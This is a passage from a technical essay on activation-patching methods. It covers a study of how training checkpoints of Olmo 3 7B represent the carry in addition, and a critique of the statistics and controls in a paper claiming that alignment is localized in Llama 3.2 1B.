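where h_D is the donor's state and α rises from 0 to 1. A smooth response makes a sudden breakdown unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, moving gradually along the misleading direction raises the output in a straight line from 1 to 5.

### Arithmetic carries across training stages

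When the patch changes both the model and the prompt, an experimenter also needs to know what changing the model does by itself. Dalton measured this in the Olmo 3 7B study mentioned earlier by testing whether the checkpoints represent the carry in written addition the same way. In 27 + 45, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens, making the tens digit 7 instead of 6.

Dalton took the internal states just before the model worked out a particular column, and replaced them with states from a problem that had the opposite carry. The donor and recipient could each be the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint or the final one. With m for the log-probability of the digit that the opposite carry would give, minus that of the correct digit, the effect was

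Δ = m(states from the opposite-carry problem) − m(donor's states on the same problem)

The second term is the same-input transfer control. In a hypothetical example, switching checkpoints lowers m by 0.5 regardless of the carry, and the opposite-carry patch lowers it by 0.2 overall. Subtracting the control gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.3, which is in the expected direction even though the raw effect is negative.

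Dalton tried 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text on 16 problems, and chose the setting that looked best, which was patching eight tokens at layer 27. On 64 new problems, with donor and recipient at the same stage, the average effect was −0.006 nats for the fine-tuned checkpoint and −0.016 for the final one. The patch never produced the full answer that the opposite carry predicted. The separate test set showed that the chosen setting did not generalize.

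Dalton then looked at reasoning the models had written naturally. Only 15 of 128 problem pairs had text that could be aligned. In these pairs the patch did favour the predicted digit, by 0.21 to 0.38 nats at layer 27 across the four combinations of donor and recipient. An effect of 0.3 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.35. The effect on the whole answer was at most 0.10 nats at that layer. There was little evidence that donor and recipient had to come from the same stage. Dalton calls these results exploratory because the main test had failed. They do not clearly locate the carry, and they provide no evidence that later training changed how the model represents it.

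In an ordinary comparison of base and tuned models, this control is the experiment itself, because the researcher wants to measure the effect of inserting the donor's state on the same prompt. It serves as a control only when the experiment also changes the prompt.

### A close look at "Alignment is Localized"

*Alignment is Localized*, by Archie Chaudhury, patches activations between Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The paper uses 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an Anthropic dataset and scores each pair by its margin, the difference in log-probability between the two answers. Replacing the activations of one layer at a time, Chaudhury found that the tuned model's middle layers raised the base model's margin most, with a peak near layer 8 of 16, while early and late layers had little effect. The paper concludes that alignment is localized,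 directional and low-rank, at least in some models.

Chaudhury's paper acknowledges that it covers one pair of models and part of one dataset, and that other architectures or prompts might give different results. In the appendix's controls, patching in the base model's own states or Gaussian noise had almost no effect, while mixing in more of the tuned state steadily increased the margin. These results make a simple coding error less likely and suggest that the tuned states matter in some way, but they leave open whether alignment is located at layer 8.

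If each patch replaced the full residual stream at every position, patching the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model. Let G be the tuned model's margin minus the base model's. Near the top of the network, a tuned-into-base patch should raise the margin by about G, and the reverse patch should lower it by about G. Chaudhury reports little effect from late layers and minimal change in the reverse direction, so G should be small. But a full patch at layer 9 has a mean effect of 160.3 nats. If G were 10, the recovery score would be 16, far beyond the tuned model. If G were close to 160, patching the late layers should also have had a large effect.

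The patch may have covered only the prompt. A late patch would then have few remaining layers through which to influence the answer, so the effect would shrink towards the top regardless of what tuning had changed. The description doesn't make clear whether this was the case. The most important omission is that the text and tables don't give a margin for either unpatched model. Reporting both margins and the patched positions would resolve the puzzle.

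An effect of 160 nats on the margin multiplies the odds by about 10⁶⁹, but over a 200-token answer it is only 0.8 nats per token. Summed log-probabilities also depend on length, and the paper doesn't report how long the answers are. A damaging patch that lowered every token's log-probability by 2 would add 160 to the margin if the rejected answers were 80 tokens longer on average. The noise control is some evidence against this, because strong noise should produce a similar shift, but the appendix doesn't give the strength of the noise. Scoring equal-length answers and reporting each answer's log-probability separately would show whether the patch favours the preferred answer or just makes the longer one less likely.

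Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so pairs on which the models differed more at that layer tended to have a smaller gain. Because Chaudhury standardized the distances but only centred the effects, a distance one standard deviation larger predicts a gain only 0.18 nats smaller, about 0.1% of 160 nats.

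LASSO shrinks coefficients, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. But when neighbouring layers have similar distances, LASSO may keep one of them almost arbitrarily. Refitting the regression on many resampled sets of pairs would show how often it selects layer 8, and testing it on held-out pairs would show whether it predicts anything. Without these checks, the coefficient doesn't support the claim that layer 8 drives the gain.

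In a low-rank test, Chaudhury rebuilt the tuned model's layer-9 activations from only their four largest components and patched in the result. The mean effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. According to the text, four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. That figure doesn't match the ratio of the two effects either, which is 160.3 / 161.6 = 0.992.

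If the 98.6% figure is right, the rebuilt activations were nearly the same as the originals by this measure, so a similar effect is unsurprising. A few very large directions, shared by both models, could account for most of that variance without having anything to do with alignment. If the 15% figure is right, the result is stranger, because the patch worked as well as the full one despite discarding most of what the model had computed about the text. There would then be a serious possibility that the effect came from damage to the model's computation.

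A direct test of this would be to rebuild the *base* model's activations from their own four largest components and patch them back into the base model. If the margin still rose by about 160, the effect would not depend on tuning. A test of whether the change made by tuning is low-rank should decompose the difference between the two models' activations.

The paper attributes the effect to preference tuning, but it describes the instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning and labels one figure "DPO→Base". Either way, the comparison covers all the training between the two checkpoints. Repeating it on a model family with a public checkpoint for each stage, such as OLMo 2, would separate the effects of the stages.

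Most of these checks would take little computing power. One sweep over 80 pairs, with two answers each and 16 layers, needs 2,560 patched runs of a small model. Chaudhury ran the original experiments on a single graphics card.
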